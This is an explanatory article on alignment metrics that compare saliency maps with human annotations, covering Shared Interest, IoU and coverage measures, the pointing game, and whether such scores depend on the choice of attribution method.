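# Saliency methods as proxies for model reasoning: alignment metrics that do not depend on one attribution technique

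## Saliency maps, human annotations and the idea of a proxy

A saliency method, or attribution method, scores each part of an input by its importance to a machine learning model's output. Researchers use these methods to find out why a model produced a given output, since a neural network's calculation involves far too many numbers for a person to follow. Much of the work concerns classifiers, which assign an input such as a photograph to one of several classes. The parts of the input are called features, and they can be pixels or small patches in a photograph, or words in a text. The scores for one input and one output make up a saliency map, which analysts often view as a heat map laid over the picture. An alignment metric measures how well a saliency map agrees with an annotation, which consists of the features a person marked as important.

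*Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where the saliency map and the annotation mark different parts of a picture. A neural network that distinguishes a thousand classes correctly classified a photograph of a snowmobile. The photograph comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and its annotation is a rectangle around the snowmobile. Boggust and colleagues made the saliency map with LIME, which blanks out patches of the picture in many combinations, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results. LIME is model-agnostic, meaning that it works on any model, because it needs only inputs and outputs. Gradient-based methods, the other large family, need access to the model's internals because they use its derivatives. Boggust and colleagues kept the five patches that most supported the prediction. The features kept in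 this way are called the salient set, and here they lay on the rider's helmet.

Snowmobile helmets often appear with snowmobiles, so a network can classify an image correctly from the helmet alone. Boggust and colleagues warn that such a model would be unreliable in real conditions. They suggest examining more pictures of snowmobiles and helmets to learn how strictly the model depends on the helmet, which a single saliency map cannot show.

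### Why researchers wanted a number

Each saliency map covers one input, and a test set may hold many thousands. Reviewing every map by hand is slow and often impossible, but an analyst who reviews only some of them tends to choose those that are striking or match what they already expected. Boggust and colleagues therefore criticise "cherry-picked" analysis.

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, measured how badly a conclusion from one map can fail. They took a model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and computed maps with SHAP, another saliency method. In one positive sentence, "memorable" received the highest score, 0.48, and "for" received almost nothing. A reader would naturally conclude that the model gives strongly positive words a lot of weight and ignores filler words. Zhou and colleagues tested the claim about positive words with a rule that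 every word at least as positive as "memorable" should score 0.48 or more. The rule held for 3.1% of the words it covered. To make it hold about 90% of the time, they had to lower the minimum score to −0.01, which reduced the rule to little more than the claim that positive words rarely count against a positive verdict. Filler words scored within 0.05 of zero only 64% of the time. Reading ten maps instead of one did not solve the problem, since almost none of the resulting rules held 80% of the time.

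Careful reading of saliency maps can also miss things. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) inspected maps for all twenty classes of a photograph collection and found nothing odd about how their neural network recognised aeroplanes. An automatic procedure that grouped similar maps then revealed that the network relied on padding at the photographs' borders. The software added this padding because the network accepts only square pictures, and for aeroplanes it was mostly plain blue. When Lapuschkin and colleagues changed the style of padding, the output changed strongly.

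A score for every input lets an analyst sort the whole test set and count how often a pattern occurs. Such a count was decisive for a dermatologist who spent half an hour with Boggust and colleagues examining a model for diagnosing melanoma. A few cases in which the salient set fell on surrounding skin or stray objects seemed tolerable, but there were so many that the dermatologist concluded, "I would discard the model." A handful of randomly chosen pictures could easily have left the opposite impression. This was one person's reaction in one session, and it doesn't show how often such verdicts are correct.

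### Where annotations come from

Computing such a score requires human annotations to compare against. Datasets seldom record which features people used to make a judgement, so researchers mostly borrow annotations made for another purpose. Boggust and colleagues used bounding boxes from ImageNet, outlines of skin lesions from a medical imaging competition, and sentences in beer reviews that annotators had marked as describing aroma, appearance, palate or taste.

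Where no annotation exists, researchers sometimes construct one. To mark the part of a face that matters for detecting a smile, *Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, 2024) uses a region drawn around the corners of the mouth, whose positions were given in the dataset. For handwritten digits, which are white on a black background, it uses the white pixels.

The quality of the evidence behind an annotation varies a good deal. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) assembles eight image datasets for testing saliency maps. For lung scans, it uses markings from up to four experienced radiologists and counts a nodule as present where at least half agreed. For photographs of pets, it uses cut-outs of the animal, on the assumption that a person explaining the label "dog" would point to the dog. The radiologists were at least looking for what the classifier must detect,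 whereas the pet cut-outs record where an animal is, and nobody asked the people who made them how they knew its breed.

### The narrow sense of alignment

In research on these metrics, "alignment" means agreement between the features a model relied on and those a person would rely on. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) defines alignment between an AI system and humans as the intersection of the model's explanation with the region an expert marked.

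In AI ethics and safety, "alignment" usually concerns goals or values. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of that literature, describes value alignment as a continuing process in which people and autonomous agents adapt to each other, and in which human values compete and change. The overlap between two sets of pixels does not measure this directly. A face classifier could rely on exactly the features a person would choose and still serve a purpose that the people in the photographs would reject. Bang and colleagues place their work within the wider field, as a complement to studies that compare a model's internal representations or mistakes with those of humans. But they measure whether a model bases its outputs on acceptable evidence, which is a much smaller question than whether the goals it serves are acceptable.

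### Two proxies

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something that nobody can observe directly. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that they use saliency methods as "proxies for model reasoning". "Reasoning" here means an account of which features the output depended on, which is coarser than a full record of the calculation. A researcher with access to the network can make that full record, but as Zhou and colleagues point out, it would be the most correct explanation and also about the least understandable. No single place in the network holds the coarser account, so a saliency method has to construct it, and must discard most of the calculation to do so.

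The annotation is also a proxy, in its case for the person's reasoning. Boggust and colleagues give two examples of how it can go wrong. A rectangle around a dog contains the whole animal, though a person may need only the face to recognise it. Any outline of a hockey puck leaves out the player and the rink, which a person may use to identify the puck because a small black disc could be many things.

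An alignment metric therefore compares two proxies, and a low score has more than one possible cause. The snowmobile network may really have depended on the helmet. LIME may have wrongly attributed the influence of something else to the helmet. Or the rectangle may be too strict, because a person looking at a blurred picture would use the helmet too. The score is the same in each case, but only the first should worry the network's developers.

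In the case studies by Boggust and colleagues, some low scores suggested problems with the human annotations. One participant, who had helped invent a saliency method, had tested it on the beer reviews years earlier by skimming a long, unsorted file. With the reviews sorted by score, the researcher found incomplete or wrong annotations that they had missed in the earlier reading. The dermatologist also hesitated over images in which the salient set included skin beyond the outlined lesion. Cancerous cells can extend past the visible border, and the dermatologist wondered whether the model was detecting changes too subtle for a human to see. Nobody examined the tissue, so this remained a conjecture, but the possibility means that a departure from the annotation is not necessarily a mistake by the model.

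### Faithful maps and plausible maps

A saliency map is faithful if it correctly shows what the model relied on, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two and that this is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

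Lapuschkin and colleagues found the opposite case, a saliency map that was faithful but implausible. They compared a neural network with an older type of image classifier on a standard set of photographs, and both were highly accurate at recognising horses. They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through a model to the pixels. The neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which had gone unnoticed until then.

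A person shown that map might well have blamed the saliency method. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the models by altering the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the older classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the neural network's hardly moved. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its prediction from car to horse. These experiments, rather than the map's appearance, established that the map was right to show the older classifier relying on the tag.

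*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that the popular method Guided Backpropagation produces nearly the same attractive outline of an object even after random numbers replace all the network's learned weights.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this distinction that tests of faithfulness should involve neither human judgements of a map's quality nor labels that people supply. A person who could tell whether a map was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the map, and human labels record what a model *should* do. By this rule an alignment metric cannot test faithfulness, because it relies on human annotations. Alone, it measures how plausible a map is. It measures the model only if we also assume that the map is faithful. The horse classifier shows why these two readings must be kept separate. Its map would have scored badly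 against an outline of the horse, and the low score would have correctly indicated a problem with the classifier. Someone using the same score to choose between saliency methods would have rejected the faithful one.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to prove unfaithful somewhere, since an approximation always loses information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs. This is a more useful standard for an alignment metric than perfection, but the user still has to show that the method is faithful enough in the case at hand. Boggust and colleagues treat that as a separate problem from their own. In MIT News' *Does this artificial intelligence think like a human?* (2022), Boggust cautioned that their technique is only as good as the saliency methods it relies on.

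### From the pointing game to Shared Interest

Researchers first compared saliency maps with annotations to grade the maps. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced a saliency method and tested how well it located objects in crowded scenes. Their test, the pointing game, takes the highest-scoring point on a map and counts a hit if it falls on, or within 15 pixels of, an annotated object of the right class. On one collection of photographs, the best version of their method scored 85.1%, against 79.3% for a simple gradient. Pointing at the centre of every picture scored 69.5%, so much of the success on that collection required no knowledge of the network. On a second collection, with more crowded scenes, the centre scored only 27.7%.

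The game was designed to exclude the network's own accuracy. It was also based on the assumption that a good map highlights the object, which is true only if the network relies on the object.

*To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?* (Prasad, Nie and colleagues, 2020) compared human-written explanations with the words that eight language models were sensitive to. A model's accuracy did not predict its agreement with people, which suggests that the comparison measures something that accuracy does not. But the paper measured sensitivity only with integrated gradients, a gradient-based method, and another method might have ranked the models differently.

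The first public version of *Shared Interest*, a demonstration at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in the same year, ranked pictures by how closely the saliency map matched the human annotation. Its designers said it did not depend on the choice of saliency method. A 2021 version added eight recurring patterns of model behaviour, and the full paper followed in 2022 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. The snowmobile is an example of the pattern that Boggust and colleagues call "sufficient context", in which the prediction is correct but the salient set overlaps little with the annotation.

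In 2024, Bang and colleagues averaged the scores over whole datasets to give each model a single score that can be reported alongside its accuracy. They used both the pointing game and a measure from Shared Interest. They counted a miss in the pointing game against the model, whereas in 2016 it had counted against the saliency map.

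## How an alignment metric scores a map against an annotation

To score a saliency map, an analyst first runs a saliency method on one input to produce the map. The analyst then selects the parts of the input with saliency above a threshold, called the salient set, S, and compares S with the annotation, G.

### From a map to a salient set

The cut is necessary because most saliency methods give every feature a graded score, whereas an annotation only separates marked features from unmarked ones. In colour photographs, a method may score the red, green and blue values of each pixel separately. Bang and colleagues combine the three into one result per pixel, because people see and mark whole pixels.

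Boggust and colleagues selected the salient set in several ways. For Vanilla Gradients, which measures how much a slight change in each pixel would affect the output, they set the threshold at one standard deviation above the map's average score, so the size of the set can vary between images. For LIME, they kept a fixed number of patches, as in the snowmobile example. For integrated gradients on beer reviews, they added words in descending order of importance until the model, given only those words, made its original prediction with 85% confidence.

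Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS), a model-agnostic method, returns a small set of features that is enough on its own for the model to make its prediction, so it doesn't require a cutoff to select features.

Scores depend on the saliency method and the cut, so Boggust and colleagues advise comparing scores only when they come from the same method and the same kind of cut.

### Three measures of overlap

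Shared Interest compares the two sets with three measures, each ranging from 0 to 1. In the formulas below, |G ∩ S| is the number of features in both the annotation and the salient set, and |G ∪ S| is the number in at least one of them. "Ground truth" is a common machine learning term for the reference answer, which here is the annotation.

- Intersection over union (IoU) = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|
- Ground truth coverage (GTC) = |G ∩ S| / |G|
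- Saliency coverage (SC) = |G ∩ S| / |S|

Suppose an annotation has 20 pixels, a salient set has 25, and they share 15. Together they cover 20 + 25 − 15 = 30 pixels, so the IoU is 15/30, or 0.50. Ground truth coverage, the share of annotated pixels that are salient, is 15/20, or 0.75. Saliency coverage, the share of salient pixels that are annotated, is 15/25, or 0.60.

Ground truth coverage, or recall, is the fraction of the annotation that falls inside the salient set. Saliency coverage, or precision, is the fraction of the salient set that falls inside the annotation. Either is easy to maximise at the expense of the other. The table below varies the salient set while keeping the same 20-pixel annotation in a 100-pixel image.

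| Salient set | IoU | GTC | SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 pixels, 15 of them in the annotation | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 10 pixels, all in the annotation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 40 pixels, including the whole annotation | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The whole picture | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| A single pixel in the annotation | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

A salient set that fills the image has perfect ground truth coverage, and a single salient pixel inside the object has perfect saliency coverage. IoU is low in both cases and reaches 1 only when the salient set matches the annotation exactly, which makes it the strictest of the three metrics. But different kinds of mismatch can produce the same IoU. A salient set that covers half the object and nothing else has the same IoU as one that covers the whole object and an equal area of background.

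The three numbers are related by 1/IoU = 1/GTC + 1/SC − 1. IoU can therefore be calculated from the two coverages, and is mainly useful as a single number for sorting. Dividing ground truth coverage by saliency coverage gives the size of the salient set relative to the annotation.

Scores on real photographs are often much lower than in the worked example. *Shared Interest...Sometimes* (Morrison, Mehra and Perer, 2023) applied the three measures to 100 ImageNet pictures, using four image classifiers and two saliency methods. Its annotations pooled the regions that participants in an earlier user study had marked as important. The best of the eight combinations of classifier and method had an average IoU of 0.264, ground truth coverage of 0.347 and saliency coverage of 0.511, so about half of the salient set typically fell outside the annotation. Saliency coverage was higher than ground truth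 coverage in all eight combinations, which suggests that the salient sets were mostly smaller than the annotations.

Cutting a map discards the differences between scores, so a pixel that barely passes the threshold counts as much as the most important one. Some metrics avoid this by using the scores directly. Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, set out five families of alignment metric, most of them in one version with a cut and another without. One of these families, the energy-based pointing game, measures how much of a map's total score lies inside the annotation:

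Σ AᵢGᵢ / Σ Aᵢ

Aᵢ is the score of pixel i, and Gᵢ is 1 inside the annotation and 0 outside. After a cut, when every Aᵢ is either 1 or 0, this formula equals saliency coverage. Without a cut, the two measures can differ widely. If 80% of the total score in the worked example lay on annotated pixels, the formula would give 0.80, although saliency coverage is 0.60.

*Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) applies both versions to medical images, calling them "top" and "all" saliency precision, and shows why a researcher might want both. A map can have its highest scores on diseased tissue and still spread most of its total score thinly over the rest of the scan. The "top" version, which uses a cut, would miss that spread.

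### The pointing game

The pointing game doesn't need a threshold either, because it uses only the highest-scoring pixel. A hit scores 1 and a miss scores 0. To score a collection of images, Zhang and colleagues divided hits by the total of hits and misses for each object category, then averaged across categories.

The pointing game needs a graded score for each pixel, whereas IoU needs only a set of pixels. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) introduces a saliency method whose masks mark each pixel as in or out, so no pixel ranks highest. Applying the pointing game therefore required adding together masks of four different sizes and blurring the result.

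The overlap alone does not determine whether a map scores a hit in the pointing game. In the worked example, the highest-scoring pixel could be one of the 15 inside the annotation or one of the 10 outside it. A map concentrated on a dog's nose would score a hit but have a low IoU against an outline of the whole dog. A map that covered the dog well but had its highest score on a stray background pixel would have a high IoU but score a miss. Bang and colleagues use both measures because the pointing game does not penalise a model for relying on a small part of the object, and IoU is less sensitive to a single noisy pixel.

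The two scores can differ widely. They compared the maps from one of their smile-detection networks with an annotation of the skin of the face. The top pixel fell on skin in 99% of pictures, but the average IoU was only 0.13. The maps centred on the mouth, a small region within the large annotation, so hits were almost guaranteed while the overlap stayed low.

Because large objects make the game too easy, Zhang and colleagues also reported results for a harder group of pictures, in which the object filled less than a quarter of the image and at least one other kind of object was present. On the harder pictures from their first collection, always pointing at the centre succeeded 42.6% of the time, about 27 percentage points less than on the whole collection. Their own best result fell by only about 13 points, to 72.3%, so the harder pictures showed more clearly what the maps contributed.

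The choice between IoU and the pointing game may matter less for comparing whole models. Bang and colleagues ranked 195 ImageNet classifiers by each measure and found a rank correlation of 0.902, where 1 would mean an identical order. Because the rankings use averages, the two measures could still disagree often about individual pictures.

*Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) notes that misses can be the most informative cases, since they may indicate that a classifier uses the background. Even a faithful map can therefore miss the annotation. For this reason, *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which introduces a new saliency method, supplements the pointing game, its energy-based version and IoU with tests that remove or restore pixels in order of importance and measure the effect on the output. These tests need no annotation, but they create images unlike any the model has seen.

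### Eight patterns of model behaviour

Boggust and colleagues define eight patterns from the overlap measures and whether the model's prediction was right. They found the patterns by sorting and inspecting examples from image and text tasks, then refined the definitions on more datasets and models.

| Overlap with the annotation | Right prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned | Confuser |
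| High SC, low GTC | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| High GTC, low SC | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Low IoU | Sufficient context | Distractor |

An analyst chooses the values that count as "high" and "low" after looking at the spread of scores for the saliency method and cutoff in use. The definitions also overlap, because IoU can never exceed either coverage. An input with high saliency coverage and very low ground truth coverage also has a low IoU, so the analyst needs a rule for which label takes priority.

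A sufficient subset is a case where the prediction is right and the salient set covers only part of the annotation. In one example, a network recognised a tractor and the salient set lay mainly on a tyre. The annotation may include more than anyone needs to recognise a tractor, or the network may depend too heavily on tyres, in which case it would fail if mud or long grass hid them. An analyst cannot tell which explanation is right from the pattern alone, but can use it to find a group of similar pictures to examine.

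Confusers often reveal problems with the labels. In one example, a network classified a picture labelled "moped" as a motor scooter, and its salient set closely matched the box around the vehicle. Many people would give the same answer, and it may not be a mistake. A distractor, by contrast, has a salient set that largely misses the annotation. For another picture labelled "moped", the network predicted "church", and its salient set was on a church in the background. ImageNet gives each picture only one label, so this prediction counted as wrong even though the picture did contain a church.

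The name "insufficient subset" can be misleading when the annotation is a box. In one example, two whippets sat in a shopping cart, and the network predicted "whippet" where the label was "shopping cart". The salient set lay on the dogs' faces, which counted as part of the annotation because they were inside the box around the cart. Saliency coverage was therefore high even though the network had apparently attended to a different object.

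The same patterns appear in text. In one beer review, a model correctly predicted the reviewer's rating for aroma, but the salient set contained the word "zilch", which described the taste. This is a case of sufficient context. Reviewers who like a beer's taste tend to like its aroma too, so a model can predict aroma ratings well from praise or complaints about something else.

An analyst can also use the measures without an existing annotation, by drawing a region on an image and checking which classes the network associates with it. Boggust and colleagues computed a saliency map for each of the thousand ImageNet classes and ranked the classes by how well their maps matched the drawn region. In a photograph of an otterhound with a person, selecting the dog's face and body returned three dog breeds, though not the otterhound, and selecting the person's hat returned "sombrero", "cowboy hat"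 and "bonnet".

When Boggust and colleagues selected the person's hand, the results included "cleaver", "notebook" and "space bar". ImageNet has no class for hands, but hands often appear in pictures of these objects. The network may have learned to rely on the hands, and the researchers regard this possibility as a reason for further tests.

### From single pictures to a whole model

Sorting inputs helps an analyst explore one model, but a developer choosing between models needs a score for each. Bang and colleagues call their average over a dataset of N inputs explanation alignment:

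EA = (1/N) Σ Aᵢ

In this formula, Aᵢ is the alignment score for input i, either its IoU or its result in the pointing game. If three pictures have IoUs of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80, the model's score is their average, 0.50. With the pointing game, the average is the proportion of hits.

Average scores can distinguish models with similar accuracy. Three ImageNet networks with accuracies of 81% or 82% had average IoUs of 0.35, 0.47 and 0.57. Their pointing game scores were 0.68, 0.88 and 0.89, so the two networks with the highest IoU were almost indistinguishable on this metric, which considers only the top pixel of each map.

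Bang and colleagues also trained three networks to detect smiles on the same data and compared their maps with annotations of several parts of the face. All three were 92–93% accurate. In the first network, the top pixel fell on the mouth in 84% of pictures. In the second, it fell on the mouth in only 0.2% and on the nose in 54%. In the third, it fell on the mouth in 39% and on the nose in 30%. If the maps are faithful, these differences would matter to someone deploying a smile detector where people wear masks.

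An average also loses information. A model with an IoU of 0.50 on every picture gets the same score as one that matches the annotation perfectly on half the pictures and misses it entirely on the rest. The second model would be far more worrying if, for example, its misses were concentrated in one group of patients. The formula also counts right and wrong predictions alike, so confusers raise a model's score. Averaging reduces the influence of occasional errors in the saliency maps, as Bang and colleagues point out, but it cannot remove an error that the saliency method makes on every picture.

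Some of the 195 ImageNet classifiers combined high alignment with low accuracy, so a good score is not a substitute for accuracy. Bang and colleagues suggest that a model can use the right region in the wrong way, for instance by recognising apples only by the colour red. Alignment on ImageNet also did not predict how well a model learned to classify a different set of pictures from one example per class. They had expected models with higher alignment to adapt better to new tasks, because people rely on the same kind of evidence when they generalise. The pictures in the new set were tiny and usually showed a single object, so they may have been a poor test of whether ignoring the background helps.

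### Two user sessions

Boggust and colleagues tried Shared Interest with two people, a dermatologist and a machine learning researcher. The dermatologist spent 30 minutes with the melanoma model, a neural network with 82.2% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on malignant and benign lesions). An interface showed each photograph with the lesion's outline, LIME's salient set, the three scores and the prediction, and could sort and filter the photographs by score or pattern. Boggust and colleagues showed examples of each pattern and asked open-ended questions, while the dermatologist decided what to explore next.

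The human-aligned examples made a good first impression on the dermatologist, who commented that "obviously it does a pretty good job." The sufficient subset examples caused some concern because the salient set sometimes left out parts of a lesion that had signs of cancer. The sufficient context and distractor examples led to the model's rejection. Some of the stray objects in them appeared only in the dataset's benign photographs. A model could use these objects to correctly predict "benign" during testing, then make the same prediction for a malignant lesion in a clinic, which is the more dangerous kind of mistake.

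The researcher, a co-inventor of SIS, spent 45 minutes on beer reviews annotated for appearance. Most reviews had high saliency coverage, meaning that nearly all the words SIS selected were in the sentences about appearance. The researcher found this reassuring. The SIS team had calculated an equivalent measure in its original work. Ground truth coverage would have been a poor guide here, because SIS aims to select as few words as possible.

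Sorting by pattern also exposed a weakness in the model, which could predict the correct appearance rating from the single word "beautiful". The researcher thought such general praise should not be enough to distinguish appearance from a beer's other qualities, and was more concerned to find that similar words also led to wrong predictions. The team had noticed years earlier that single positive words could produce high ratings, but the researcher had not spotted particular words such as "beautiful" as quickly before.

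High saliency coverage is only weak evidence for SIS itself. The researcher reasoned that a model ideally learns the right features, and that a good saliency method will then select words from the right sentences. But a word such as "beautiful" can come from the right sentence even when the model treats it as general praise, and if the model used words from the wrong sentences, a faithful method would have to report them.

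Two experts used the tool in the sessions and found things that mattered to them, but this does not establish that it works better than the alternatives. Boggust and colleagues did not give another dermatologist the same photographs unsorted, and the SIS researcher could compare the tool only with memories of an earlier analysis.

Praise for a tool is especially weak evidence when its makers are present. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (*"Yours is better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, 2012) conducted 450 interviews in Bangalore and found that people were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it. Novelty can have a similar effect. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (*Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, 2026) gave 48 people pairs of devices and programs that differed only in appearance and in whether they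 were labeled "old" or "new". Up to 77% preferred the version labeled "new". The dermatologist's criticism of the melanoma model is less open to this objection than the compliments to the interface, since rejecting the model was not an obvious way to please anyone.

Two sessions are more than most research of this kind includes. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explaining AI and found that only 128 included a study with human participants.

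A larger experiment shows how much individual responses can vary. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose skin lesions, first with only an AI system's predictions and then with explanations added in words and marked regions. The explanations raised average balanced accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%. But 34 dermatologists improved, 20 did worse and 22 showed no change, so a session with just one of them could have suggested any of these effects.

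## What it can mean for a metric not to depend on the saliency method

The dermatologist who rejected the melanoma model had seen only LIME's maps. Boggust and colleagues did not repeat the session with another saliency method, so we don't know whether the dermatologist would still have rejected the model. They could have used the same formulas, because they designed the metrics to be "agnostic" to the saliency method, or method-independent. This differs from "model-agnostic", which describes saliency methods rather than metrics.

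Calling a metric method-independent could mean at least four things:

- It accepts the output of any saliency method.
- It gives a model the same score under every method.
- It ranks models in the same order under every method.
- It supports the same verdict under every method, such as whether a model is fit for use.

Identical scores across saliency methods would be the hardest to achieve, and would guarantee identical rankings and verdicts. But a metric can be useful without identical scores. Suppose three models score 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 under one saliency method, and 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60 under another. The order is the same, so a developer looking for the best of the three would choose the same model either way. But a hospital that requires at least 0.25 would reject all three under the first method and accept all three under the second. Verdicts can also stay the same when the order changes,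 for example if two models swap places but both stay above the hospital's minimum.

### What Shared Interest claims

Boggust and colleagues claim only that their metrics accept any saliency method's output. They used four methods in their main examples and tried several others in an appendix, including Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM is a gradient-based method that scores the coarse grid of a network's last convolutional layer, so it produces smooth, continuous regions. In ImageNet pictures of vehicles, the researchers found examples of all eight patterns of model behaviour under each of six methods, and concluded that Shared Interest works with a variety of methods.

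Finding an example of each pattern is a fairly easy test to pass, because the analyst chooses what counts as a high or low score separately for each method, and a large enough collection of pictures will probably contain an example of each. Boggust and colleagues did not count how many pictures kept the same pattern when the method changed. All eight patterns can evidently appear even under Guided Backpropagation, one of the six methods they used, although Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps depend very little on what the network has learned.

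According to the same appendix, scores are not identical across saliency methods. Vanilla Gradients often marks scattered pixels, and continuous regions like Grad-CAM's often score higher. For example, suppose an annotation has 40 pixels. One method marks 10 scattered pixels, all inside the annotation, and another marks a solid block of 40 pixels, 30 of them inside. The scattered pixels have perfect saliency coverage, but their IoU is 10/40, or 0.25. The block includes 10 background pixels, but its IoU is 30/50, or 0.60. Because of such differences, Boggust and colleagues advise against comparing scores across saliency methods.

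Shared Interest advises keeping to one kind of threshold for a similar reason. The main text calls the method "robust" to the choice of threshold, but the appendix shows that the scores change with it. The paper tests thresholds at the average saliency, at one and two standard deviations above it, and at various percentages of the image. Stricter thresholds raised saliency coverage and lowered the other two measures. The tool remained useful, however, since an analyst could find informative examples under many different thresholds.

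Shared Interest sorts the inputs of one model and was not built to rank models, so its designers had no reason to claim that rankings or verdicts would stay the same across saliency methods. Those questions arose later, when researchers began to use the scores to compare models.

### The argument from better saliency methods

A metric is only as good as the saliency method behind it, but Boggust and colleagues argue that because theirs accepts any method, it will improve as saliency methods do. Their reasoning can be set out in four steps:

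1. The metric needs only a salient set to compare with the annotation.
2. Any saliency method can supply a salient set.
3. Saliency methods will become better at showing what models rely on.
4. The metric will therefore improve without a redesign.

The formulas support the opening step because they use only the number of pixels in S, in G and in both, regardless of what produced S. They therefore treat faithful and unfaithful maps the same way. The step holds only for metrics that compare sets, so it does not apply to the pointing game.

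Any method can supply a salient set in a weak sense, because an analyst can always apply a cutoff to its map, but the same cutoff does not suit all maps equally well. If an analyst always keeps the top 10% of a 100-pixel picture, the IoU with a 50-pixel annotation can't exceed 10/50, or 0.20, however faithful the map is. With a 10-pixel annotation, it can reach 1. Boggust and colleagues recommend a fixed percentage only where annotations are of similar size, as in some medical images, and otherwise prefer a cutoff based on the saliency values or on the model's behaviour.

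Even with a sensible cut, the set S may mean different things for different methods. When Boggust and colleagues used Vanilla Gradients to search for the classes that matched a drawn region, they took absolute values, so a pixel counted as important whether changing it would raise or lower the output. With LIME, they kept only patches that supported the prediction. S therefore contains the features the output is sensitive to when the method is Vanilla Gradients, and evidence in favour of a class when it is LIME. A low score means something different for each method, even though the formulas are the same.

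Predicting that saliency methods will improve requires a standard for improvement, and the alignment score cannot be that standard. If a new method raised a model's average IoU from 0.2 to 0.5, its maps might reflect the model's reasons more accurately, or they might just highlight more continuous regions. A more faithful method could also lower the score, as with the horse classifier.

Boggust and colleagues suggest, as future work, that their metrics could help test faithfulness. In tests like the one by Adebayo and colleagues, researchers replace a network's learned weights with random numbers and measure how much each pixel's saliency changes. Boggust and colleagues propose measuring the change in coverage or IoU instead. If a map still covered the dog after the network had lost everything it had learned about dogs, that would be evidence against the saliency method's faithfulness. This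 test would use the annotation only to detect a meaningful change in the map, without assuming that a faithful map must match the annotation.

If independent tests did show that a new saliency method was more faithful, the formulas could stay the same, but an analyst would have to choose a new cutoff and new values for "high" and "low". Earlier scores would no longer be comparable with new ones. A developer who had tracked a model's average IoU over several releases and then changed methods could see a large jump even if the model had not changed. The developer could restore the comparison by running the new method on the old releases, if someone had kept them, but a reader who has only the published score of somebody else's model could not.

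The argument therefore supports a more limited conclusion than the one Boggust and colleagues draw. A user can change the saliency method and keep the same formulas, and if there is separate evidence that the new method is more faithful, the new scores will measure alignment better.

### What is gained by accepting any method

This limited form of independence is still useful in practice. Companies often let customers send inputs to a model and receive outputs without revealing its internals. Outsiders cannot apply gradient-based methods to such a model, but they can apply LIME and SIS, and the same formulas work with the resulting maps. A metric that required gradients would exclude these models, including some that outsiders have good reason to examine.

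A metric that accepts maps from more than one saliency method does not tie the definition of alignment to a single method. Bang and colleagues, for instance, used Grad-CAM only on the 150 of their 195 ImageNet models that contain convolutional layers, which scan a picture with small filters. They could score the other 45 as well because their formulas also accept maps from Vanilla Gradients.

Finally, a user can discard a discredited saliency method and keep everything else. Keeping the annotations matters most because they take a lot of time and effort to collect, as Boggust and colleagues note. A hospital that paid specialists to outline thousands of lesions would not want to lose the use of those outlines because one saliency method was discredited.

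### The same models under two saliency methods

Bang and colleagues' study of 195 classifiers shows how much scores can change with the saliency method. The models came from a public collection and had between 1 million and 200 million parameters, with accuracies spanning more than 25 percentage points. They compared the models' saliency maps with ImageNet's bounding boxes, using Vanilla Gradients for all 195 models and Grad-CAM for the 150 with convolutional layers.

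The 195 models' average IoUs were between 0 and 0.2 with Vanilla Gradients and between 0.1 and 0.6 with Grad-CAM, so a score of 0.15 would be high for the first method but low for the second. Bang and colleagues reported averages of 0.35, 0.47 and 0.57 for three similarly accurate networks. These almost certainly come from Grad-CAM, since they are all above 0.2. Elsewhere, in an example that illustrates Vanilla Gradients, they report an average of 0.13 for a small network with only 63% accuracy. Comparing that figure with the 0.35 would mean comparing saliency methods as much as networks.

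The two methods also used different thresholds. For Vanilla Gradients, Bang and colleagues set the threshold one standard deviation above the average, because the average itself gave broad, unfocused regions and two standard deviations above it sometimes left too little to measure. For Grad-CAM, they used a fixed threshold of 0.5 after observing that average saliency varied from nearly 0 to almost 1 across models, and judged the results balanced across annotations and maps of different sizes. But a fixed threshold of 0.5 would keep very little of a map that averages near 0 and most of a map that averages near 1, so some of the spread in the Grad-CAM scores could come from how much of the image the maps covered.

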